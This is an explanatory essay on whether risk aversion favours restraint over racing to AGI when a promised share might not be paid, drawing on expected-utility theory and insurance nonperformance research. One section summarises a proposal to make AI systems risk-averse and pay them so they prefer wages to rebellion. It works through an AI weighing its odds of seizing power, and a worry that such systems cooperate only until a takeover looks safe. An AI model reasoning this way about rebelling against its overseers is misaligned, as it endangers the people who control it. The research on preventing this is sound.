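# Restraint or racing in AI when a promised share might not be paid

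## Why risk aversion is said to favour restraint

An AI race is a contest between states or companies to be the first to build AI so capable that its owner pulls ahead of everyone else, perhaps permanently. One common argument for staying out of such a race, or leaving it, rests on risk aversion, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff. Racing is a gamble because the winner may gain enormously, while the loser may come under the winner's control permanently. An agreement to hold back and share the benefits looks like a sure thing, so a cautious government should accept it even if racing has a somewhat higher average payoff.

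### The race and what losing it would mean

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a party races if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly in order to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others do. AGI is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. In practice, racing means refusing rules that would slow one's own laboratories and trying to slow the rival's. Restraint means giving up or slowing the attempt, usually in return for a promise, here a share of what AI yields.

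The two states usually discussed are the United States and China. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the race" into the title of its 2025 plan for AI, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, have both argued that democracies must develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do.

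Whether China is running the same race is much less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little sign, at least in public, that Beijing is trying to beat Washington to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it were committed to racing. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have led Chinese developers to compete "along other axes of progress". Still, Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold. The argument from risk aversion doesn't depend on whether China is racing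 now, because it applies to any party that thinks a race has started or is about to start and must decide whether to join.

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage makes the race frightening. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a lead, technological or otherwise, big enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The size of the lead required changes over time. EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The advantage also requires more than the power to destroy, since a nuclear state can wreck a rival that it could never govern.

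*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers expect a lead in AI to become domination. They think that once AI systems do most AI research themselves, each advance will speed up the next, and a small lead will widen until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its better AI to build better weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation or missile defences that cancel its nuclear deterrent. At that point the leader could shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent, which for the loser would mean subordination, or lasting domination by a rival.

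How bad subordination would be depends on the winner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urging America to race were reportedly read in Washington, wants the United States, once it is sure of winning, to offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of a possible moratorium, models this as a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where coming first brings no edge, to 1, where the winner takes everything and the loser faces subordination.

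There are good reasons to doubt that the stakes belong at the top of that scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that domination would require a very long lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how a marginal edge in one frontier model would lead to military domination. If they are right, losing would be less bad and winning less valuable, so the choice between restraint and racing would matter less. The standard argument still rests on the premise that the winner could dominate, which most of the people it is meant to persuade accept.

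### Concave utility and the price of a gamble

Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how strongly a decision-maker prefers it. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under expected utility theory, the decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

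Utility that rises with resources at a falling rate is called concave, and anyone with concave utility is averse to risk. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they already are. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, but a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 for it and a pauper can't.

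Suppose a coin toss will leave a person with a total wealth of either 100 or 400 dollars, an average of 250. If her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, every doubling is worth the same to her. The two outcomes then have utilities of 4.61 and 5.99, which average 5.30, the logarithm of 200. So 200 dollars is her certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount she values exactly as much as the gamble. She would accept any guaranteed sum above 200 dollars instead of the toss, giving up as much as 50 dollars of average payoff to avoid the risk.

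A more risk-averse person would give up more expected money for certainty. Relative risk aversion, written γ, measures how sharply the utility curve flattens. The standard family of utility functions is u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln x when γ = 1. A decision-maker with γ = 0 is risk-neutral and values the toss at its expected value of 250 dollars, while one with γ = 2 values it at 160 dollars.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish the larger ones. The mean coefficient was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Logarithmic utility, which most versions of the argument about AI adopt, has a coefficient of 1, so it is a fairly moderate assumption. However, these estimates concern consumption and investment, which are very different from a government weighing the risk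 of its own subjugation.

### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

The engineer Eric Drexler applied this reasoning to AI in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). The talk begins with two parties who each hold half of a fixed quantity of resources, say one unit. Whatever one gains the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

If the total grows by 50%, both parties could be better off. But if one takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with 0.15 units, down from 0.5. Ordinary economic growth looks like this over any period that governments plan for, which is why fighting over shares can seem worthwhile.

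Drexler then supposes that AI multiplies the total by a thousand within the span of one decision. The party that ends up with only a tenth now has 100 units, two hundred times its starting position. An even split gives each side 500 units, and taking everything gives 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.5 units to 500 adds 6.9 to utility, while going from 0.5 to 1,000 adds 7.6. An even split therefore provides about nine-tenths of the utility gain from taking everything. Trying to take everything also provokes conflict that a fair offer would avoid. Given that risk, Drexler concludes that the attempt has negative value and that each party does best to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair.

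With logarithmic utility, growth favours restraint by raising what a party loses if it tries to take everything and fails. The extra utility from having everything rather than half is always 0.69, whether the total is 1.5 units or 1,000. Suppose a failed grab returns the party to its original half unit. If the total grows from 1 unit to 1.5, the party should gamble its even split on taking everything whenever the chance of success exceeds 37%. If the total grows to 1,000, it should do so only above 91%.

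Few parties could honestly claim odds like that. In a later essay, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler writes that a contender cannot know which research lines will succeed, how much automated research will speed them up, or what its rival has built in secret or already stolen. The contender may not even know whether its own systems will work against an enemy that adapts.

In a 2024 essay also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler notes that logarithmic utility values a rise from 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year exactly as much as a rise from 100 million to 200 million, whereas most people would care far more about the first. Correcting this defect would strengthen his argument, because anyone with those preferences has a γ above 1 and should favour the sure share even more.

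Other limits weaken the argument for restraint. Some people want status or power over others for its own sake, and greater total resources do little to satisfy them. Drexler calls the desire for power over others "problematic". He also relies on the claim, which he states but defers discussing, that stable defences are possible even when one party holds far more than another. Without such defences, the party with 100 units would be rich but unable to protect itself.

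### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, reach a similar conclusion without discussing shares. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that matched recent American ones, which set off calls in the United States to race harder. Goldstein and Salib replied that a closer contest is a reason to race less.

One argument for restraint uses a hypothetical ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets 50 million dollars and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts at the 9.5-mile marker, with the opponent at mile zero, might reasonably run. If both start at mile zero and must either win or lose, they should run as fast as they can. But if they can agree to cancel the race, that is obviously best, because nobody gets shot, even though nobody gets the money.

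Parity lowers the expected payoff of racing and widens the spread of possible outcomes, and a risk-averse party dislikes both. Calling off the race yields less here than it does for Drexler, since it only preserves the status quo, but it is still the better choice because the loser's outcome is so terrible. Goldstein and Salib then argue that restraint can also bring gains, since growth, scientific progress and cures for diseases do not require either side to dominate the other. They sketch a joint US-Chinese laboratory as one way to get them.

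They consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line and each further step ahead may be worth more than the last, which gives a leader good reason to press on. They accept that such races are possible but answer that level rivals are on the flattest part of the curve, where extra effort gains the least and the other side can match it. That seems right, but it means the footrace analogy persuades parties who believe they are level and gives little reason for restraint to a government convinced it is close to winning.

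### A share that is certain to arrive

The argument can be reduced to a small calculation. Suppose a party ends up with 1 unit of resources if it loses the race (D), 1,000 if it receives a half share (S), and 2,000 if it wins (W). The probability of winning, p, is 50%. Assume for now that a party that abstains is certain to receive its share.

The race is worth 1,000.5 units on average and the share is worth 1,000, so a risk-neutral party is almost indifferent and leans slightly towards racing. A party with logarithmic utility prefers the share, which gives it an expected utility of 6.9, against 3.8 for racing. Its certainty equivalent for the race is about 45 units, meaning it would be about as satisfied with a guaranteed 45 units as with the coin toss. Those 45 units are little more than 2% of what the winner gets, and the half share is over twenty times larger.

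| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Sure amount worth as much as the race | Chance of winning at which racing matches the half share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 1,000.5 | just under 50% |
| 0.5 | 523 | 70% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45 | 91% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.95% |

At γ = 2, a party would give up the share to race only if its chance of losing were no more than about one in two thousand. As γ rises further, the value of the race falls towards 1 unit, its worst possible outcome. For a very cautious party, the probabilities hardly matter, and the choice depends on the worst outcomes, which are 1,000 units for restraint and 1 unit for racing.

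That comparison assumes the share is certain to be paid, which is the only reason restraint guarantees at least 1,000. Likewise, Drexler's smaller party keeps its tenth, and both of Goldstein and Salib's runners walk home once they have agreed to stop. If a stronger party can break its promise, the abstainer's worst case is whatever it has left after the breach. The standard argument that risk aversion favours restraint therefore holds only if the share is certain, or if a party that abstains and is cheated still ends up better off than one that races and loses.

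## Comparing worst cases when the promise may fail

A promise that may be broken adds a fourth outcome, B, which is what an abstainer has left if its rival withholds the share. A party that races still gets W with probability p and otherwise D. A party that abstains now gets S with probability q and otherwise B, so restraint is a gamble too at any q below 100%.

An option's floor is the worst outcome it can lead to, however unlikely. Racing has a floor of D. Even a 1% chance of a breach lowers the floor of restraint from S to B. Whether risk aversion still favours restraint depends mainly on whether B is above, equal to or below D.

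### The trust that restraint requires

The expected utility of racing is p·u(W) + (1−p)·u(D), and that of restraint is q·u(S) + (1−q)·u(B). Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the required trust, the lowest probability of payment at which restraint is at least as good as racing:

required trust = [p·u(W) + (1−p)·u(D) − u(B)] / [u(S) − u(B)]

The numerator is how much better racing is than a broken promise, and the denominator is how much better a kept promise is than a broken one. If the numerator is zero or negative, racing is no better than a broken promise, and the party should abstain even if sure the rival will cheat. If the result is above 100%, even a guaranteed share is worse than racing.

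The table uses the figures from the earlier example (D = 1, S = 1,000, W = 2,000 and a 50% chance of winning) and varies only what is left if the promise is broken.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Required trust if B = 10 | Required trust if B = 1 | Required trust if B = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | no promise is enough | no promise is enough | no promise is enough |
| 0.5 | 69% | 71% | 72% |
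| 1 (logarithmic) | 33% | 55% | 66% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 99.5% |

A risk-neutral party races in every column, since it leans slightly towards racing even when the share is certain. For other parties, the effect of greater caution depends on B. When B is 10, greater caution soon removes the need for trust. When B is 1, it lowers the required trust to 50% but no further. When B is 0.1, it first lowers the required trust, then raises it to almost 100%.

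### Why Pratt's theorem does not settle the choice

The last column looks odd because people usually assume that a more risk-averse person prefers the safer option. That assumption rests on a theorem that the statistician John Pratt published in 1964, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* states and proves. Suppose one person's utility curve bends more sharply than another's at every level of wealth, as measured by −u″/u′, the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls. Pratt showed that her utility is then a concave function of the other person's, and that she will pay at least as large a risk premium to get rid of any gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent.

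Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, start from an equivalent definition by the economist Menahem Yaari. One person is more risk-averse than another if she takes a sure outcome over a lottery whenever the other person would. Both definitions compare a gamble with a sure outcome. A certain 1,000 units is worth 1,000 at every γ, while the certainty equivalent of a gamble falls as γ rises. Greater risk aversion can therefore only move the choice towards the sure outcome.

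If both options are gambles, both certainty equivalents fall as risk aversion (γ) rises, and the one that starts higher may fall faster. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to pay and a broken promise leaves 0.1 units. At γ = 1, restraint is worth as much as a guaranteed 398 units and the race as much as 45, so restraint is far better. At γ = 2, restraint is worth about 1 unit and the race about 2, so the more cautious party should race even though the probabilities and payoffs haven't changed.

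Economists have long known about this limit. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, called the usual measures "generally too weak for making comparisons between risky situations". HET Website works through his counterexample, in which an investor splits one unit of wealth between two risky assets, with no safe asset available. One asset pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The other pays the same amount plus either 2 or minus 1, depending on a separate coin toss. In the example, one investor does best with a quarter of her wealth in the riskier asset, while a second investor, more risk-averse by Pratt's measure, wants more than a quarter.

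The second investor differs from the first in caring ten times as much about money when she is poor, meaning when the basic asset has paid nothing. In that state the extra toss is a good bet, because it adds half a unit on average and an extra dollar is worth nearly as much to her after she wins the toss as after she loses it. Because she cares more about that state, she wants more of a gamble that improves it on average.

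Pratt's ranking does hold under some kinds of added risk. Kihlstrom, Romer and Williams (1981), in *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, considered people whose wealth is the sum of two independent random amounts, one of which they can pay to remove. The more risk-averse person still pays more to remove it, provided that at least one of the two people does not become more averse to a gamble of fixed size as she gets richer. The utility functions behind the table meet that condition. However, this result doesn't help the argument for restraint, because the risk of a broken promise falls only on the party that abstains and so isn't an independent background risk shared by both options.

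*Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2023) explains the distinction in terms of insurance. Yaari's ordinary ranking ranks people by how much they want full insurance, which removes a risk completely. Ross's stricter ranking ranks them by how much they want partial insurance, which removes only some of it. A share that is certain to arrive works like full insurance against losing the race, so the ordinary ranking is enough for the standard argument, but not when the share is in doubt.

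A different result does cover some pairs of gambles, and it explains the three columns of the table. *Playing it Safe* (2023) traces it to several earlier papers, including Hammond (1974) and Jewitt (1987). Each gamble has a curve showing the probability of ending up at or below each level of resources. A lower curve is better because it means less chance of a poor result. If the curves of two gambles cross once, and a person prefers the gamble whose curve is lower up to the crossing, then anyone more risk-averse than that person will prefer it too.

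Racing always looks better at the highest payoffs, because only a racer can get W. If B is above D, restraint looks better at the lowest payoffs, so the curves cross once and greater caution can only favour restraint. The same holds if B equals D and the promise is more likely to be kept than the race is to be won. But if B is below D, racing looks better at both extremes, and restraint can look better only in between. The curves then cross twice or not at all, so the result no longer supports restraint.

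### If a broken promise is as bad as a lost race

When B equals D, the formula becomes simpler:

required trust = p × [u(W) − u(D)] / [u(S) − u(D)]

The fraction compares the gain from winning with the gain from receiving the share, both measured from subordination. It equals 1 plus a second term, which is the utility gained by winning rather than sharing, divided by the utility gained by sharing rather than being subordinated. At γ = 0, the second term is just over 1, so the fraction roughly doubles p and the required trust is slightly above 100%. At γ = 1, the term is 0.69 divided by 6.91, or about a tenth, and the required trust is 55%. At γ = 2, it is about one part in two thousand.

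More risk aversion therefore lowers the required trust towards p, but never below it. A very cautious party hardly cares whether it ends up with 1,000 units or 2,000 and wants above all to avoid ending up with 1. Racing avoids that outcome with probability p and restraint with probability q, so the party picks the option with the higher probability of avoiding it.

If p is at least as high as q, racing is better for anyone who prefers more to less. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. Racing has a 50% chance of success, so it pays 2,000 on tickets 1 to 50 and 1 on the rest. The rival is 40% likely to pay the share, so restraint pays 1,000 on tickets 1 to 40 and 1 on the rest. Racing pays more on tickets 1 to 50 and the same on the others, so it is better whatever the shape of the utility curve. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. The result holds even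 if the same draw doesn't settle both gambles, because expected utility depends only on how likely each outcome is.

Risk aversion can therefore change the decision only if q, the probability that the rival pays, lies between p, the party's chance of winning, and the probability of payment that a risk-neutral party would require. With even odds of winning, that range runs from 50% to 100%. If the party thinks its rival is 52% likely to pay, it should race at a risk aversion of γ = 1 and abstain at γ = 2. If it thinks payment is 48% likely, it should race however cautious it is.

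A party that is far behind needs much less trust. With a 10% chance of winning, the required trust is 20% for a risk-neutral party, 11% at γ = 1 and 10% at γ = 2. Even a risk-neutral government in that position should accept some promises that it expects its rival to break. For a leader with a 90% chance of winning, the required trust at γ = 1 is 99%, and above a 91% chance no promise is enough. Greater risk aversion would lower the 99% figure, but not below 90%.

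Both p and q are the party's own estimates, so a party that overestimates its chance of winning will require more trust before it chooses restraint. At γ = 1, a government with even odds that believes it has a 70% chance would require 77% trust instead of 55%. Greater caution cannot make up for the error, because the required trust cannot fall below the government's estimate of its chance of winning.

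### If a broken promise leaves the abstainer better off

Suppose instead that an abstainer whose rival cheats still gets more than the loser of a race, perhaps because it has avoided the losses of racing. The required trust then falls much faster as γ rises. With B at 10 and even odds of winning, the required trust is 33% at γ = 1 and zero from about γ = 1.23 upwards.

The certainty equivalent of the race drops from 45 units at γ = 1 to 2 units at γ = 2. Once it falls below 10, the party prefers 10 units for sure to the race. Restraint gives it at least 10 units, so restraint is the better choice even if the promise is worthless. Restraint is again a safe option, though it now guarantees B instead of S.

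This holds for any party with some chance of losing, including a strong favourite. With a 90% chance of winning, the required trust is 99% at γ = 1, but at γ = 2 the race is worth slightly less than 10 units and no trust is needed. The standard argument still holds here, without relying on anyone's good faith, if the worst case under restraint is better than the worst case under racing and the party is cautious enough to give that difference a lot of weight.

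### If a broken promise is worse than a lost race

Now suppose a broken promise leaves the abstainer with less than a defeated racer gets. If p is at least as high as q, racing is still better for everyone. If q is higher than p, restraint offers a better chance of a good outcome, but racing offers a better worst case.

With B at 0.1 and even odds of winning, the required trust falls from just over 100% for a risk-neutral party to a minimum of about 64% near γ = 0.85. Up to that point, more caution favors restraint because the party cares less about having 2,000 units instead of 1,000. Beyond it, the difference between 1 unit and 0.1 units matters more, and the required trust rises to 66% at γ = 1, 95% at γ = 2 and 99.5% at γ = 3. The same kind of reversal occurs in the theory of insurance that might not pay.

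A shortcut makes the climb easier to follow. When γ is well above 1, the utilities of 1,000 and 2,000 units are both so close to the top of the scale that the difference hardly counts. What remains is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it is, which gives approximately:

highest acceptable risk of a breach = (1−p) × (B/D)^(γ−1)

If B equals D, the fraction is 1, and the party accepts a risk of breach as high as its risk of losing the race. If B is a tenth of D, each increase of 1 in γ divides the acceptable risk by ten. If the party has an even chance of losing the race, the acceptable risk is 5% at γ = 2, 0.5% at γ = 3 and 0.05% at γ = 4. A promise that is 99.9% reliable is therefore good enough at γ = 3 but not at γ = 4.

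For any q below 100%, a sufficiently risk-averse party should race. This doesn't hold when payment is certain, because the worst outcome of restraint is then S. Risk aversion itself pushes towards racing only when B is below D. When B equals D, a party may still race because it distrusts its rival, but greater risk aversion never turns it from restraint to racing. When B is above D, greater risk aversion always favours restraint.

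Being far behind gives much less protection here. With a 10% chance of winning and B at 0.1, the required trust is 20% for a risk-neutral party, 33% at γ = 1 and 91% at γ = 2. A laggard with γ = 2 would thus refuse a promise it considered 90% reliable and enter a race it expected to lose nine times out of ten, because being cheated is worse than losing and a party that cautious gives the difference great weight.

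The cautious party's choice is also very sensitive to small differences between the worst outcomes. At γ = 2 with even odds, it needs 75% trust to choose restraint if a broken promise would leave it 0.5 units, but no trust if it would be left with 2 units, a difference of only 1.5 units out of a possible 2,000. At γ = 1, the same difference lowers the required trust only from 59% to 50%. So the more risk-averse someone assumes governments are, the more their conclusion depends on accurately ranking two kinds of subordination.

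### An AI system offered 394 dollars

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies a very similar calculation to an AI system that must choose between restraint and rebelling against the people who run it. It proposes that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and pay them for their work. A system that ended up with goals its developers never intended might then prefer its wages to a risky attempt to seize power.

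The example uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the system's willingness to take a gamble of a given dollar size doesn't change as it gets richer. Its utility is also bounded, because it approaches 1 as wealth grows but never exceeds it.

The system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring an arbitrarily large fortune, with a utility of practically 1, and failure would leave nothing, with a utility of 0, so rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. The system thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that the humans will pay the promised sum x and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. Cooperation is better when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, so x must be more than 100 × ln(51), or about 393 dollars. Forethought rounds this up to 394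 dollars.

In the terms used above, a failed rebellion and an unpaid wage both leave the system with zero, so B equals D. Forethought's rule is that humans can make some deal whenever the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, which is the same lower limit on required trust. The sum needed rises as trust falls toward that limit. Forethought's formula gives 69 dollars if payment is certain, 179 dollars if it is 60% likely and 622 dollars if it is 50.1% likely, while at 50% no sum is enough.

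Forethought concludes that such a system cares more about how credible an offer is than how big it is. The system would choose a 51% chance of 394 dollars over an outsider's promise of the whole universe if it thought the promise had at most a 50% chance of being paid. In *Risk-averse AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, says that above about 500 dollars only credibility counts. A guaranteed 800 dollars gives the system a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%.

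That lesson applies to states only if their utility is bounded too, and power utility has an upper bound only when γ is above 1. Suppose a party has even odds of winning, a promised share of 1,000 units and a broken promise as bad as a lost race, but the prize for winning rises to a million units. At γ = 1, the required trust rises to 100%, and with a larger prize no level of trust would be enough. At γ = 2, the required trust stays at about 50% however large the prize becomes. Estimates of risk aversion from studies of consumption and investment fall both above and below γ = 1, so an argument that relies on a government being indifferent to the size of the prize needs extra caution.

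The size of the share also matters little to a party that is cautious enough. At γ = 2, cutting the share from 1,000 units to 10 raises the required trust only from 50% to 56%. If a rival would be more likely to pay a small share because it is much easier to give up, a very cautious party should prefer the small share. A party with logarithmic utility should not, because a share of 10 units is worse for that party than racing, even when payment is certain.

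The example carries over less well in other respects. Forethought assumes that an unpaid system and a failed rebel end up with the same amount, and a small change to that assumption has a large effect. If a broken promise left the system 100 dollars worse off than a failed rebellion would, no payment could persuade it to cooperate at 51% trust. It would have to believe that the humans were at least 82% likely to pay. The two bad outcomes may not be equal for a state either.

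A promise of half of everything AI yields is also different in kind from a small offer. An offer worth 394 dollars in present value comes to about 10 cents a day, which a company can pay for years and build a record of keeping its word. The half share is more like the offer of more than half the universe's resources that Forethought thinks a risk-neutral system would require. Forethought warns that the system might not believe such an offer. A state could accept payment in instalments, but the first few would give it little evidence about whether the rival would still pay once it no longer had any reason to fear a race.

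Developers could, in principle, choose how cautious an AI system is, whereas nobody chooses γ for a government. But Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that developers can feasibly train risk aversion only on low-stakes gambles. According to Forethought, their experiments found that it carries over to astronomically high stakes substantially but imperfectly. Applying the usual estimates of γ to governments also requires extrapolating from small stakes to enormous ones, and economists have no comparable way to test it.

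Extreme caution doesn't always lead to cooperation either. Forethought points out that a system that is too risk-averse would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of 394 dollars. In the formula above, this happens once the coefficient is raised from 0.01 to about 0.07. A very cautious state might similarly prefer a small, nearly certain gain from cheating on an agreement to a larger, less certain gain from keeping it.

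Forethought also concedes that the deal fails for a system that is almost sure its rebellion would succeed. A commenter on *Risk-averse AIs* worries that cautious systems might accept deals only until a takeover becomes safe enough. A state whose prospects improve could do the same. If γ = 1 and B equals D, the trust required rises from 11% to 99% as the state's chance of winning rises from 10% to 90%, so a promise that was ample when it signed may no longer be enough to keep it in the deal.

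The choice of utility function matters most when a broken promise is worse than a lost race. For the same four outcomes, including a B of 0.1, the required trust is just over 50% under Forethought's function and 95% under power utility at γ = 2. Forethought's function counts the drop from 1 unit to 0.1 as a loss of nine-tenths of a unit, which is trivial beside the hundreds of units at stake elsewhere, while power utility counts it as a loss of nine-tenths of everything the party has left. Power utility seems closer to how a people already under foreign control would see a further loss, but that is a judgement about what subordination is like, which measuring risk aversion cannot settle.

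## Insurance that might not pay: theory and experiments

A homeowner whose insurer refuses to pay after a fire has lost both the house and the premium, so she would have been better off uninsured. Economists call this risk contract nonperformance. An insurer may go bankrupt, dispute the claim or point to an exclusion. The homeowner resembles an abstainer who is worse off after a broken promise than a defeated racer is (B below D). Since the 1980s, economists have studied how much insurance a cautious person should buy when it might not pay, and they have tested the answers on students, money managers and farmers.

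### A policy that pays nine claims in ten

*Contract nonperformance risk and uncertainty in insurance markets* (Biener, Landmann and Santana, 2019) reports a large experiment on insurance that might not pay. In the experiment, a person has 210 units of money and a 30% chance of losing 150. A policy against the loss costs 50 and pays nine valid claims in ten.

Without the policy, she ends up with 210 or 60. With it, she has a 97% chance of ending up with 160, either because she suffers no loss or because the insurer pays. In the remaining 3% of cases she suffers the loss, receives nothing and is left with 10. In the notation of the race, W is 210, D is 60, S is 160 and B is 10.

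The table gives the sure amount that she would value as much as each choice, with the same utility functions as before.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | No policy | Policy that always pays | Policy that pays nine claims in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 165 | 160 | 155.5 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 144 | 160 | 147 |
| 2 | 120 | 160 | 110 |
| 3 | 100 | 160 | 54 |

Both policies cost more than they pay out on average, so a risk-neutral person buys neither. At the same price of 50, the policy that always pays is worth buying for γ above about 0.3, but the unreliable policy is worth buying only for γ between about 0.7 and 1.7. Anyone more cautious than that would rather face a 30% risk of falling to 60 without insurance than a 3% risk of falling to 10 with the unreliable policy.

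Economists first found this pattern in a model where buyers choose how much cover to take. In *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance*, Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1987) proved that if the insurer might not pay, a more risk-averse person may buy more or less cover than a less risk-averse one. In their numerical example, the buyer has a 20% chance of a loss, and cover costs 30% more than it pays out on average. If the insurer always pays, the best level of cover rises steadily with risk aversion, from 52% of the loss to 95%. If the insurer fails to pay one claim in ten, the best level peaks at about 77% and then falls.

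Schlesinger and Schulenburg warned against giving this too much weight, because they could produce the fall in demand only by assuming more risk aversion and more frequent defaults than seemed realistic. They found that demand peaks at a relative risk aversion of about 6, measured at the buyer's starting wealth. In the table's example, demand disappears at a much lower risk aversion, because the loss takes a larger part of the buyer's wealth and the premium takes most of what remains. Their warning is therefore reasonable for ordinary household insurance but less convincing for a state that could lose nearly everything.

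They also considered a policy that refunds the premium whenever it doesn't pay the claim. The usual result then returns, and more risk-averse people buy at least as much cover as others. The refund leaves a buyer whose claim isn't paid exactly where she would have been without insurance, which corresponds to B = D. This result agrees with the earlier finding that greater caution never turns a party from restraint to racing when B = D.

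In 1990 Schlesinger and Neil Doherty extended the model. *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous* (Peter and Ying, 2017) summarises their finding that most of the standard predictions about insurance fail once the insurer might default. Greater risk aversion need not raise demand, and people may not want full cover even at a fair price.

### Why the most cautious buyer buys nothing

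The economist Daniel Clarke proved a theorem about this possibility while studying index insurance, which is sold to poor farmers. It pays out according to a measurement, such as the rainfall at a nearby weather station, rather than the farmer's own loss. It is cheap to run because nobody has to inspect the fields. But pests or a local storm can destroy a crop while the station records good weather, and then the farmer has paid the premium and gets nothing. A farmer with a good harvest can also receive a payment.

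Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, proved that as risk aversion grows without limit, the optimal amount of insurance that might not pay falls to zero. An infinitely risk-averse farmer cares only about the worst outcome. Reliable insurance improves that outcome by covering the loss of her crop, but unreliable insurance makes it worse because she may lose both the crop and the premium. She therefore buys none at any positive price, however rarely the policy fails.

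His proof holds even when buyers are ranked by Ross's stricter measure of risk aversion. The theorem is the insurance version of the earlier result that a sufficiently cautious party should race if B is below D and the promise is uncertain.

Clarke's second theorem covers the cases in between, for the two families of utility functions that economists use most. If the policy costs more than it pays out on average (an unfair price), demand starts at zero, rises with risk aversion and then falls. Risk-neutral people refuse because of the cost and extremely cautious people because of the worst case, so only those in the middle buy. If the price is favourable, risk-neutral people want as much cover as they can get, and as risk aversion grows, demand either falls throughout or falls, rises and falls again. A laggard in an AI race is in a similar position when its rival offers a generous share,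 which is why greater caution only raised the trust it required when B was below D.

Clarke showed that no risk-averse person should buy insurance if the chance of being paid after a loss is no higher than the price of one dollar of cover. For example, if a dollar of cover costs 60 cents and the policy pays after only half of all losses, the buyer loses money on the policy on average even in years when she has a loss. This resembles the rule for races in which B equals D, where no degree of caution justifies restraint if the rival is less likely to pay than the party is to win.

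To see whether real products pass such tests, Clarke compared maize yields and weather readings from 31 subdistricts of a developing country between 1999 and 2007. He estimated that no risk-averse farmer there should buy rainfall cover priced at more than 1.75 times its average payout. All the unsubsidised Indian policies for which he had prices cost at least that much. Clarke suggests that farmers who bought little cover may have been making a sensible choice, which would also explain why the most risk-averse bought least. That pattern had puzzled economists, who blamed low demand on poor understanding or a lack of cash. He also cites a Kenyan health insurance scheme whose customers did not fully trust the insurer to pay valid claims, and there too the more risk-averse people bought less.

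### What people will pay for an unreliable guarantee

These results assume that buyers maximise expected utility, but real buyers seem to dislike unreliable guarantees even more than that assumption predicts. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a 125,000-dollar house with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay up to 700 dollars a year for full cover. For a policy with a 1% chance of not paying after a fire, the median fell to 500 dollars.

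Expected utility theory predicts a far smaller discount. With logarithmic utility, someone willing to pay 700 dollars for the reliable policy should pay about 693 for the unreliable one. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty concave utility functions, some with extreme risk aversion, and none produced a discount larger than 1.4%. People in two other surveys wanted discounts of 25% to 30% for the same 1% risk. One group was 75 professional money managers, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

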